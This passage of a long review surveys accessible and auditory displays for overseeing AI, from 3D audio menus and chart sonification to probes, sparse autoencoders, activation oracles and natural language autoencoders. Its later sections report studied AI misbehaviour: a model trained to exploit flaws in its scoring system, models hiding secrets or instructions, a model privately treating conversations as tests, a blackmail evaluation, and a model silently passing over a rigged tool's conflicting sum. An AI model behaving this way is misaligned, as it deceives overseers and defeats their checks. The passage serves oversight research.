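| Measure | Visual menu | Screen reader | 3D audio menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to find an item | 3.4 seconds | 7.6 seconds | 14.5 seconds |
| Wrong selections per task | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
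| Usability | Not scored | 88.8 | 64.2 |

Perry suggests that turning the head takes time, and takes longer when the target is further away. Extra sounds were also hard to separate. In early tests, playing all the items at once overwhelmed people, so the final version played only three.

With practice, average times across the two menu shapes fell from 16.1 to 13.0 seconds (19%) with the 3D menu and from 8.4 to 6.9 seconds (18%) with the screen reader. Perry sees the 3D menu's larger drop in seconds as a sign that it could eventually become faster than the screen reader. But if both kept improving at those percentage rates, the 3D menu would still take nearly twice as long.

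Perry also cites an experiment by Sodnik and colleagues with the opposite result. People had to report how a text was aligned, which words were bold, italic or underlined, and how many rows and columns its table had. They took 3 minutes 12 seconds with a voice that changed position and pitch and 8 minutes 38 seconds with a screen reader and braille display, with about the same accuracy. The task probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. In Sodnik's, the voice's position gave people part of the answer, whereas someone looking for "walnut" in a menu needs only the word.

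Bergamino and colleagues tried a less radical change. They kept VoiceOver but made each item's voice come from a direction matching its position on the screen. They hoped that blind and sighted coworkers could then both refer to "the top-right control". Thirty-two sighted people, who could not see the screen, used the keyboard to make a shopping list from 20 items in five columns. Half heard ordinary VoiceOver and half heard the spatial version. Afterwards, both groups tried to reproduce the layout by placing labelled tags on a grid.

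Errors averaged 17.5 squares per person with the spatial version and 26.6 with ordinary VoiceOver, but the difference was not statistically significant. Missing items, rather than misplaced ones, account for almost 8 of the 9 squares between the groups. Each missing item counted as seven squares of error, and people who heard ordinary VoiceOver left out 24 items in total, compared with 6 for those who heard the spatial version. The people with spatial sound may have remembered more items, perhaps because they spent 50 seconds longer exploring. Workload and usability scores were nearly the same.

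Sighted beginners poorly represent the people who would use these tools most. In Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah's *ToPSen* (2025), 12 blind and 12 sighted programmers worked by ear in the same simple editor. The expert blind programmers kept track of the code's structure and their place in it, while the sighted programmers concentrated on the content of each line and paid little attention to its position. Blind users might get more from spatial sound, since some studies have found that they locate sounds better than sighted people do, but they would also be faster with an ordinary screen reader. Bergamino and colleagues cite a study in which spatial sound helped many blind and low-vision people stay oriented, while some long-time screen-reader users found it unnecessary or more demanding.

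### Charts for blind readers

Charts are the most relevant example for dashboards, because people use them to notice trends and outliers. *VoxLens* (Sharif, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which screen-reader users spent 211% more time on online charts than other people and extracted information 61% less accurately, even when the charts came with a written description or a table of the data. *GeoVisA11y* (2026) explains that neither is enough, because a table makes broad patterns hard to find and a fixed description gives readers only its writer's interpretation.

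VoxLens adapts an existing chart with one line of code, added by the web developer. The reader can then ask questions aloud, hear a summary or play the data as musical notes. In tests, 21 screen-reader users were 122% more accurate and took 36% less time than people without VoxLens. Those people were participants in a previous study, according to the University of Washington's *VoxLens* (2022), a news article about the project. Differences between the two groups could explain part of the gain, though probably not a doubling of accuracy. In a later study, *Understanding and Improving Drilled-Down Information Extraction from Online Data Visualizations* (2023), screen-reader users were more accurate than people who did not use screen readers.

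These are the best numerical results for either approach, and they favour adaptation. But VoxLens handled only charts with a single series of data, and its question mode recognised keywords such as "maximum" and "median". Language models now allow much freer questions, but an overseer still has to suspect a problem before asking about it. Asking for the highest cost, for example, would not reveal that an agent has been repeating the same cheap action for an hour.

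Zong, Pedraza Pineros and colleagues (2024) object to starting from a chart, because a blind analyst must then specify a chart they cannot see before they can hear the data, and the sound can represent only what that type of chart shows. Their tool, Umwelt, instead generates a chart, a structured text and a sonification from the same data. The user can create them in any order or leave one out. The three stay linked, so selecting part of the text highlights the same data in the chart and restricts the sound to it. Daniel Hajas, a blind researcher, helped to design Umwelt.

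Five expert screen-reader users, all blind or with low vision, tried Umwelt. They moved between representations to get an overview and then the details, and chose whichever suited them at the time. They also thought Umwelt would help them communicate with people who rely on other senses. The study examined how participants worked but not their speed or accuracy, so it supports the reasoning behind Umwelt but does not show that Umwelt outperforms a tool like VoxLens.

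Scatter plots are harder to translate into sound than bar or line charts, because playing the points from left to right does not produce a clear trend. TapNav uses touch to restore some of the layout. The user places a sheet with physical markers over a touchscreen. When they touch a marker on the edge of the chart, a voice describes what lies in line with it, for example that four films have a critics' rating of 8.5. They can then explore just those films. TapNav's speech adapts as the content changes, whereas older tactile sheets usually matched a single picture.

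Twelve blind and low-vision people used it to explore a scatter plot of film ratings and a list of bank transactions. They said the markers helped them predict what they would hear and gave them less to remember. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues did not establish that people found trends more accurately, but they cite some evidence of this from a system called ChartA11y, where vibrations tied to positions on the screen helped people detect trends in scatter plots more accurately than sound alone.

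### When to adapt and when to build

Adapting a visual tool is better when people need exact words or numbers, already use a screen reader well, or have to discuss the same screen with sighted colleagues. It is also the only practical option when an overseer uses many programs that other companies control. But it works only if those programs label their contents, and many do not. Perry cites a 2022 survey in which over 97% of website home pages failed accessibility guidelines.

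Building for hearing from the start makes more sense than adapting a visual tool when the layout carries meaning that speech would lose, or when people need to monitor something while looking elsewhere. The designer needs access to the underlying data, and users need time to learn. Designing for hearing is not enough by itself. The 3D audio menu, for example, gave people more to listen to but no new information.

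The choice between the two can depend on how long the sounds take to learn. Suppose a purpose-built sound conveys the state of the six agents in five seconds, while hearing every cell of the dashboard takes 30. An overseer who checks 20 times a day would save about eight minutes a day. If the sounds take ten hours to learn, the overseer would recover that time after 72 working days. If the team redesigned the dashboard every three months and changed the sounds each time, the overseer would never recover it. The calculation would change if the sounds also revealed faults that the overseer would otherwise have missed.

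A designer can often get much of the benefit without new sounds. The program that would generate the sounds could instead write "Five agents running, agent four stopped" as a heading at the top of the existing dashboard. A screen reader could speak it in a few seconds, sighted colleagues could read it, and nobody would have to learn what new sounds mean. The overseer would still have to check the heading, so they would also need an alert when an agent stopped between checks.

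## Showing people the internals of an AI model

Emacspeak could speak today's date because the calendar program had stored it as a date. A neural network's activations, however, are long lists of unlabeled numbers, so someone has to work out what they represent before a designer can choose whether to show it with a gauge, a graph or a sentence. Researchers have tested displays of models' internals on people directly, so there is less need here to borrow findings from hospitals and cockpits. But they have mostly measured whether people understood or liked a display, and seldom whether anyone used it to catch a fault.

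### From a list of numbers to a display

Making the display takes five stages: recording activations, decoding them, labelling the results, selecting a few and showing them on a screen. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) go through all five in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, using SAEfarer, a tool for examining models that sort text into categories. Their example model classifies news articles as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. It splits an article into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has its own activation, in this case a list of 768 numbers. Kerrigan and colleagues record the activations at one layer.

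The simplest decoder is a linear probe, which estimates the answer to one question that a researcher has chosen in advance, such as whether a text is about sport. The researcher trains it on texts whose answers are already known. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

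The h's are the numbers in the activation, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, 2 and 1, and the sport probe had learned weights of 1 and −0.5, with b = 0. The total is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a probability of about 82%. An activation of 3 and 3 also totals 1.5 and gives the same probability. The probe outputs only its estimate for the one question, so its output doesn't show any other differences between the two texts.

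A sparse autoencoder needs no question in advance. It is a small network that researchers train to describe each activation with a handful of features and then rebuild the activation from them:

f = the k largest values of (E × h + a), with all the others set to 0

ĥ = D × f + c

Here h is the whole activation, f holds the feature strengths, ĥ is the rebuilt activation, E and D are tables of weights, and a and c are constants. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make ĥ as close to h as possible. Kerrigan and colleagues used 6,144 features and allowed eight to be active for each token.

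A two-number version has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and constants of zero. The encoder multiplies the activation (2, 1) by each direction, which gives strengths of 2, 1 and 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. If only one feature may be active, the encoder keeps only the third, which is the strongest, and the rebuilt activation is 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.76, 1.32). The squared error is 0.24² + 0.32² = 0.16, or about 3% of the original's squared length of 5. A display would show "feature 3: 2.2" and leave out the missing 3%, which might be noise or might be the information an overseer needed.

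Features come without names, so a person or a language model usually reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label describing what they have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that researchers score such a label by how well it predicts when the feature is active. A label can therefore score well by describing something that tends to accompany the real trigger, and then fail on new data. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, call explanations of this kind superficial and instead train a language model to describe a feature from its direction inside the network.

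SAEfarer ranks the 6,144 features by their relation to the model's mistakes, because there are too many to inspect one by one. To find out why the model labels science stories as Business, a user can list first the features whose texts are most often mislabeled this way. These features accompany the mistake but do not necessarily cause it.

| Stage | In SAEfarer | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
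| Record | Activations from one layer | Whatever only the other layers contain |
| Decode | 768 numbers become eight active features | The part of the activation that the features cannot rebuild |
| Label | The user infers a concept from example texts | Weaker or stranger uses of the feature |
| Select | A ranking brings a few features to the top | Features unrelated to the chosen mistake |
| Render | Short snippets with the active token underlined | The rest of each article |

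### Gauges for a chatbot

*Dashboards for AI* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) argues that AI systems need visual instruments, as cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers. A chatbot can converse about anything, but it may be unable or unwilling to put some facts about its internal state into words. The paper proposes a display beside the conversation with live readings of how the system represents its user and itself. One gauge might show whether the system is treating the conversation as fiction. A sign that it is judging the user negatively would need to be as prominent as a low-fuel light.

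The proposal assumes that neural networks contain representations people can interpret, which Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledge is controversial. They argue that even a few readings would be useful for a system people can only partly interpret. They leave open whether a system could learn to make its instruments give false readings.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a dashboard that uses linear probes to read the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot model. Each activation is a vector of 5,120 numbers. Four gauges beside the chat show the model's apparent estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a percentage. The user can also pin a value, such as "male", and have the chatbot answer again.

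Chen and colleagues had no real conversations labelled with these attributes, so they had language models play users of each kind. This produced 13,900 conversations, and they trained the probes on 80% of them. The best probes were right 94 to 98% of the time on role-played conversations held back from training. With 19 real people, the gauges for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns. Averaged over all turns, they were right 70% of the time for men and 59% for women.

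Those figures compare the dashboard's readings with the person, but an overseer needs to know whether the readings match the model. The dashboard identified one man as a woman, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses to him. The reading was wrong about him, but it apparently matched whatever was shaping the chatbot's answers. Chen and colleagues saw this happen several times.

Their better evidence comes from altering the model by pushing its activations toward, say, a poorer or richer user. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it. GPT-4 then correctly matched the answers to the kind of user they were meant for in 93 to 100% of cases. In one alarming example, the chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but with the user's status set to low, it answered that there were no direct flights.

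The gauges use different probes from the ones that produced those results. To get a reading, the software adds the words "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation and probes the activation there, so the model might be producing a guess that played no part in its reply. This is less of a worry because probes that read the user's own message were nearly as accurate, and steering the model with the gauge probes still worked for 80 to 93% of the questions.

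The 19 participants planned an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. They used an ordinary chatbot for either the first or the last task and the dashboard for the others. Nearly half of them identified biased answers. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to low on the dashboard, and got eight days. So people using a display of internals did find real faults in the chatbot's answers. The study cannot show how many they would have found without the display, for instance by telling the chatbot that they were poor. Also, 16 of the 19 were students or researchers. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it had described them correctly, although a correct description of the user is a weak reason to trust the chatbot's itinerary.

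### Feature pages, graphs and animations

A feature page helps people discover what a model represents, whereas a gauge is useful only if designers know in advance what to measure. In SAEfarer, the page for one feature shows snippets of articles with a coloured line under the tokens that activate it, next to a table of how the model classified those articles. The user can also type a sentence to see whether it activates the feature. Neuronpedia, a public website, has similar pages for generative models and lets visitors turn a feature up or down to see how the model's output changes.

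Older research on image recognition suggests that examples are a good way to present a feature. The examples can be photographs that strongly activate the feature or synthetic images that a program has optimised to activate it as strongly as possible. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021), Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues had people study one kind and then choose which of two new photographs would activate the feature more. People were right 92% of the time after seeing photographs, which had been meant only as a baseline, and 82% after seeing synthetic images. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

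Five doctoral students who work on interpreting models tried SAEfarer for half an hour each. They liked the rankings but wanted to see more of each article. Some found features on which the model was often wrong in an understandable way, but they could not tell from a snippet whether the model or the dataset's answer was wrong. Most also wanted to see every feature active on a given piece of text, as would an overseer examining one suspicious output.

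*ConceptViz* (2025) describes another visual tool for exploring features. Users found it easy to use and said they would use it again. Like the comments on SAEfarer, these responses are evidence that people liked the tool, but they don't show whether people reached correct conclusions with it.

An attribution graph shows how a model's features lead to one another and finally to an answer. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic made one for the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. As Šekrst and Geld recount, the graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before Claude Haiku 3.5 answered "Austin". The researchers then replaced that feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The swap should have failed if the graph had been wrong about Texas.

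The features in the graph belong to a substitute network that researchers train to imitate the original model, so a graph that describes the substitute accurately can still be wrong about the original. Intervening on the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did, reduces that risk. Each graph also takes a great deal of human effort, as Šekrst and Geld note.

Monitor, which the nonprofit Transluce released in 2024, is quicker to use. It lists AI-written descriptions of the neurons that are active in a conversation, groups similar ones, and lets the user strengthen or suppress a group. Transluce's best-known example is a model's wrong answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Monitor listed neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8. Suppressing these neurons led the model to give the right answer. A list of concepts can therefore suggest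 the cause of an error, although an overseer who did not already know that the answer was wrong might have skipped over the list.

Live displays of training are easier to follow because the networks are tiny. In *NeuroViz* (2026), Sharma and Rawassizadeh draw a network as dots and lines. Green pulses run forward as it processes data, red pulses carry the error back, and each weight changes when its red pulse arrives. Thirty-one graduate students tried each of seven tools for five to seven minutes. They gave NeuroViz the highest average usability score, 81 out of 100, followed by TensorFlow Playground at 78. They also rated it slightly higher for trust, but the study didn't give them a fault to find, so it didn't test whether that trust was justified. The example network classifies irises from four measurements. A model with billions of connections would need billions of lines, so someone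 overseeing its training would have to rely on summaries, like the curve of error over time that NeuroViz also draws.

### Sentences about activations

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". Since 2025, researchers have increasingly trained language models to decode an activation and describe it in one step, so the display is a written sentence.

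An activation oracle answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, begin with a copy of the model they want to study. They give it a question preceded by some placeholder tokens, and insert one recorded activation at each placeholder:

h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here v is the recorded activation, h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, and the bars mean length. Dividing v by its length keeps its direction but discards its strength. Karvonen and colleagues then train the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about hidden instructions the model had received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and others require the oracle to give the words just before or after it.

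The oracles clearly outperformed other methods when tested on models with secrets, but they were still often wrong. In one test, a model had learned to give hints about a word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internals. In a test with hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%.

An oracle's right and wrong answers are worded alike. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle answers in a plain sentence with no sign of certainty, and that asking it to state its confidence in words does not solve this. A gauge at least shows a percentage, even if the percentage is badly calibrated. An oracle also cannot always put into words what an activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that develop blind spots for particular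 concepts through fine-tuning. If such an oracle reports no sign of deception, the overseer cannot tell whether there was none or whether the oracle has lost the ability to report it.

A question can also plant an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe an oracle that they asked about a reply concerning electronic locks, and that invented a rationale about memorable brand names. Their own method does without questions. It uses two copies of the model. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close match, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure as:

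score = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the descriptions are no better than guessing the mean, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score does not measure whether the text is readable, and some early runs produced garbled text while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both copies on summaries written by Claude, and penalise the verbaliser for drifting from that style.

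### Whether a good match makes a true description

Šekrst and Geld think the score tests the wrong thing. They argue that a sentence may hold enough information to identify an activation while giving a false account of what the activation does in the model, just as a library shelf mark is enough to find a book but contains nothing about the plot. Fluent English makes this worse, because a regulator who has read about a model's "thoughts" in the press may take the sentence as testimony.

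There are three replies in the work of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French, and the score fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information. They also changed the meaning and watched the model. Claude Opus 4.6, asked for an odd number under instructions that rewarded even ones, usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers were penalised, converted the change back into an activation, and added it to the model, which then gave odd numbers more often. (A similar edit to make it rhyme with "mouse" instead of "rabbit" worked about half the time.)

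Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits show a causal link, but not that they show the description is correct. The edit may act like a new instruction, which would have the same effect whether the original state was a belief about rewards or something else.

The third reply is practical and more persuasive. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some that paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply. The descriptions were accurate enough to point to the fault, and the training data independently confirmed it.

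False details are common, however. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions of a text on Korean history and found plausible references to sources that the text never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check only claims about the text, because they had no independent record of what the model was doing.

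Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, substantially reduced the false claims for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by having an AI judge reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones for a short period at the end of training. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Scores on all their tests improved over the first 100 rounds of training, but some declined with further training even as the reconstructions continued to improve, as one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's objection.

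An overseer also needs to know whether the description provides information that the conversation doesn't. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B could judge a writer's native language, for example, more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the writer's essay. But the far more capable Claude Opus 4.8, given only the essay, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either. Bazzani and Mossing also cite research in which several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript for predicting how a change in the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

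The descriptions also take time to read. Each is about 500 tokens, or perhaps 375 words, which takes a minute and a half at 250 words a minute. Reading fifty would take an hour and a quarter and cover only 50 tokens of a conversation that might contain thousands. In practice a program has to search or summarise the descriptions first, and information can be lost at that stage too.

Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, present a public version of the method on Neuronpedia, with a prominent warning about invented claims. They also gave it features from sparse autoencoders instead of activations. This sometimes produced sensible labels, though they say they do not know why.

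### What people do with what they see

Showing people how a model works can help them understand it but make them worse at overseeing it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked online volunteers to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some saw only the formula's prediction, while others also saw how it weighted each fact about the apartment. When the formula used only a few facts, people who saw the weights were better at anticipating its predictions. But they were less able to spot and correct its large mistakes on unusual apartments, seemingly because they had too much information. A price formula is far simpler than a language model, but the result is a reason to measure how well people detect a model's mistakes separately from how well they understand it.

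The closest recent experiment compares two visual tools. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a grid with a row for each token of a prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the words closest to the model's state at that point. A technique called the logit lens finds these words by applying the model's final step early. The user can drag a cell from one prompt to another. For example, if the user drags a cell from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum, the model places the Colosseum in Paris.

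The grid can show things that a finished answer does not. In an early workshop with philosophy students, one wrote a prompt that paired "king" with "queen" and "actor" with "actress", then stopped after "pilot". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final output was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was unsure what to conclude from this in general. Ten of the 13 students had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, the coloured grids that researchers normally use for such results.

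Lincroft and colleagues then gave 32 non-experts PatchLens and 29 others Transformer Explainer, an established tool that shows how the parts of a language model fit together. Afterwards everyone answered 13 questions about how such models produce text.

| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 7.4 of 13 | 8.7 of 13 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
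| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |

The difference in correct answers was not statistically reliable (the 95% interval runs from 2.8 fewer with PatchLens to 0.3 more), and one question used a term that only Transformer Explainer had taught. But PatchLens users found their tool less mentally demanding and rated their understanding at least as highly, without scoring better. Similarly, the redesigned agent trace that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested left overseers more confident about errors they had missed, so ease of use is a poor substitute for testing people on questions with right answers.

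One compromise is to put a written explanation under each picture. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, had an AI model write captions for heatmaps, scatter plots and graphs of another model's internals. Eighteen computer science students then answered nine comprehension questions. Novices got 95% right and the most experienced got 100%, which Eidt and Feldhus take as a sign that the captions helped novices to catch up. But nobody answered the questions without captions, so the questions may simply have been easy. Students rated the heatmap lowest for ease of use, even with its caption.

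Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closest to comparing features with sentences directly, but their readers were AI agents. They asked the agents to investigate a model that had secretly learned to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify this root cause without the model's training data. A sparse autoencoder did not reliably help, because it turned up features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but never for the idea that connected them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions did not help agents find significantly more of the habits. People might benefit less than the agents did, because an AI agent can read thousands of descriptions without tiring.

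The evidence supports investigating a fault by first reading written descriptions of the model's internals and then checking them with a slower method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum and Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had used an answer it had worked out earlier. An attribution graph then showed a feature for "ends in 91" outweighing one for "ends in 92". Reading the graph took expertise, but it provided a specific claim that an expert could test.

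| Form | Most useful for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge | Watching one known quantity during a conversation | The percentage looks equally trustworthy for everyone, even if the probe is less accurate for some |
| Feature page | Exploring what a model represents | A snippet omits the context that would explain the example |
| Attribution graph | Tracing the steps behind one answer | It describes a substitute network |
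| Animation of training | Learning how a small network changes | It gives no idea of a network too large to draw |
| Sentence | Deciding what to investigate | An invented detail reads as smoothly as a true one |

### Faults of the display and faults of the signal

When a display of a model's internals fails, redesigning it may not help, because the fault may lie in the underlying signal. One of the doctoral students called SAEfarer a nice tool that would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs", meaning the sparse autoencoders. Some features had no clear meaning, and a better layout would not have given them one. The missing context in the snippets, however, was a fault of the display, because the software had the whole article and showed only part of it.

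Whether a signal reaches the display can depend on which layer is read. In the audit of the model that exploited its scoring system, descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned the flaws in that system, while those from two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular habits but not the flaws.

Showing people only a sample of a model's internals can falsely reassure them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 was treating a conversation as a test, using descriptions of the model's internals at 50 random tokens in each reply. They found such signs in more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned the possibility in writing. But on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions revealed less than the model's written remarks, apparently because those remarks took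 up a small part of a long reply and the random sample mostly missed them.

Eidt and Feldhus extracted 667 claims from ELIA's captions and verified 628 of them (94%) against the data behind each picture. A caption could pass this check by accurately describing a graph that misrepresented the model. They tested the graphs separately by disabling the features and paths identified in them, which changed the model's output much more than disabling random ones.

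Faults in the signal can also damage trust in a well-designed display. In a pilot of PatchLens, a stray space at the end of a prompt led to misleading results, and two users lost confidence in the tool. Lincroft and colleagues fixed the problem in the software that prepared the prompts and did not need to change the grid.

Designers can test the signal and the display separately. They can test the signal without users, on models with planted faults, and test the display by feeding it readings they know are correct. Suppose the signal picks up 80% of faults and people notice 70% of those when the display shows them. Together they catch 56% of faults (0.8 × 0.7). Perfecting the display alone would raise that to 80%, and perfecting the signal alone would raise it to 70%.

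## Putting the internals of programs and models into sound and speech

Some early programmers monitored their computers by ear. *Siren Songs and Swan Songs* (Vickers and Alty, 2003) recounts an often-repeated story that they tuned AM radios to the interference from their machines and learned to recognise the sound of a malfunctioning program. Researchers have since run controlled experiments on turning ordinary programs into sound. We know of no similar experiment on the internals of neural networks, so most of the evidence in this section comes from debugging.

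### Programs as music

Vickers and Alty's system, CAITLIN, turned programs written in the language Pascal into music. It gave a tune to each kind of loop, which repeats a block of instructions, and each kind of selection, which chooses between blocks. CAITLIN played the tune when the program entered the loop or selection, and usually played an upside-down version when the program left. In between, it held a note to show that the program was still inside. A loop within a loop added a second held note, so the two sounded as a chord. Whenever the program tested a condition, CAITLIN played a major chord if the result was true and a minor chord if it was false.

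Suppose a loop should read ten records and then stop. The programmer expects to hear ten major chords and then a minor one. If the minor chord comes after three, the loop has stopped too early.

*Musical Program Auralization* by Vickers and Alty reports two experiments. In the first, 22 computing students listened to the tunes without seeing any code. They identified the exact type of loop or selection, out of eight, 46% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Most of their mistakes were between closely related types, and they confused loops with selections only 3% of the time. They correctly judged whether one structure was inside another or came after it 97.5% of the time.

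In the second experiment, another 22 students had up to ten minutes to find a single logical error in each of eight short programs. They had the code, a description of what the program should do, and its expected and actual output. For half of the programs they could also play the music. They found 60 of 88 bugs with music and 46 of 88 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.175).

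Music clearly helped with two of the programs. In one, the programmer had written AND instead of OR, so a loop ended too soon. In the other, one of four similar and complicated conditions was wrong. Neither program's output showed where the bug was, but listeners could hear which part had gone wrong.

When Vickers and Alty gave more weight to bugs in complex programs, music's overall advantage became significant. This is weaker evidence than a planned test would give, because they chose the weighting after seeing the results. The weighting also made the program with four conditions, where music had already helped, count about two and a half times as much as an average program.

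The students reported a higher workload with music, though they were new to it. Musical training made no difference. The study used only bugs that changed the route the program took, because CAITLIN could represent little else. A program that used the wrong interest rate but followed the right route would have sounded normal.

### Sound compared with a visual debugger

The students in the CAITLIN experiment had no visual tool that showed the program running, so the experiment could not show whether music was better than a picture. *Empirical studies on programming language stimuli* (Stefik and Gellenbeck, 2010) compared sound with a visual debugger, using Sodbeans, a programming tool with spoken cues that was originally designed for blind people. Sighted programmers did significantly worse with sound alone than with the visual debugger or both together. The combination did not help at first,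 but after some practice people answered questions about the program better with it.

Training also mattered in Stefik's *An empirical comparison of program auralization techniques* (2005). Participants debugged a roulette game, a cash machine and an address book with no sound, with music, or with music and lyrics. Music helped with the cash machine but not reliably with the others. People who heard lyrics without training did worse than those who worked without sound.

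Sound can convey a good deal by itself. In *WAD* (Stefik, Alexander and colleagues, 2007), people using an audio debugger understood about 86% of what a program did as it ran, including changes in its variables. This result doesn't show that they would have understood less from a screen.

Other designs represent how code is organised rather than what it does when it runs. *Eliciting programming challenges faced by developers with visual impairments* (2016) describes cues by Stefik and colleagues that change when the next statement belongs to a different block. In *Program Comprehension Through Sonification* (Berman, 2011), 24 software professionals and students worked on two Java programs with and without sounds for their classes and methods. The sounds did not save time overall, and they were better for telling two parts of a program apart than for identifying a particular part. Similarly,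 CAITLIN's listeners knew they were hearing a loop but often could not say which kind.

A designer of sounds for AI oversight might therefore use them to signal that a model has switched to a different kind of activity.

### Listening to algorithms that learn or search

*SonOpt* (Asonitis, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2022) turns the progress of optimization algorithms into sound. These algorithms search for good compromises between two goals, such as reducing a bridge's cost and its weight. They keep a population of candidate designs and try to improve it over many generations. On a graph of cost against weight, the best designs found so far form a curve along which reducing one increases the other.

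SonOpt makes two sounds from this curve. For the first, it draws a straight line between the ends of the curve, measures how far each design lies from the line, and uses those distances as the shape of a sound wave. The tone is mellow if the curve is smooth and harsh if it has gaps. The second sound starts only when some designs survive unchanged from one generation to the next. Each survivor adds an overtone that depends on its place on the curve. As a search settles, the first sound usually becomes simpler and the second richer.

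Asonitis and colleagues demonstrated how SonOpt responds to two standard algorithms. The demonstration does not establish whether a listener could tell a finished search from a stuck one, since designs would survive unchanged in both cases.

They also describe two related projects. Lutton and colleagues conveyed the progress of a search by changing how faithfully a familiar song played. Lyu and colleagues built a virtual environment in which people adjust a neural network's settings and hear the effect.

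*Using growth transform dynamical systems for spatio-temporal data sonification* (2021) describes a method for producing sound directly from a system's training. The method uses the learning task's measure of error and its gradients, which indicate how to reduce that error. A set of oscillators represents the quantities the system is learning, and the listener hears their sum. Each oscillator's frequency is a shared baseline plus an individual offset, and both can change at every step. Evidence that the method helps anyone notice failed training is still missing.

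In *Listening to Black Boxes* (2026), Barry Yu, an undergraduate, maps the internal values of neural networks to pitch, loudness and timbre. He uses the repetitive structure of large language models to arrange the sounds in time. These models consist of many similar layers, so one natural version would play the layers in order. Yu also asks whether a better model might sound more beautiful. His project description mentions no listening test, so this remains an idea to explore.

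Networks trained on audio are a special case because their features can be turned back into sound, unlike a language model's feature for legal contracts. *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Music Classification* (2016) describes listening to what such a network has learned. A feature that responds to drums, for example, can produce something like drums.

### Why activations are harder to hear than loops

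A language model has far too many activations to play them all as sound. The chatbot behind Chen and colleagues' dashboard has 40 layers, each with 5,120 numbers per token, which makes about 205,000 numbers for every token. A CD plays 44,100 samples a second on each channel. At that rate, with one number per sample, the sound for a single token would last 4.6 seconds.

The wave would also have no meaningful shape, because the numbers in an activation have no natural order, unlike SonOpt's designs, which run from the cheapest to the most expensive. An engineer could shuffle the numbers' positions and rearrange the model's weights to match, and the model would give the same answers but sound different.

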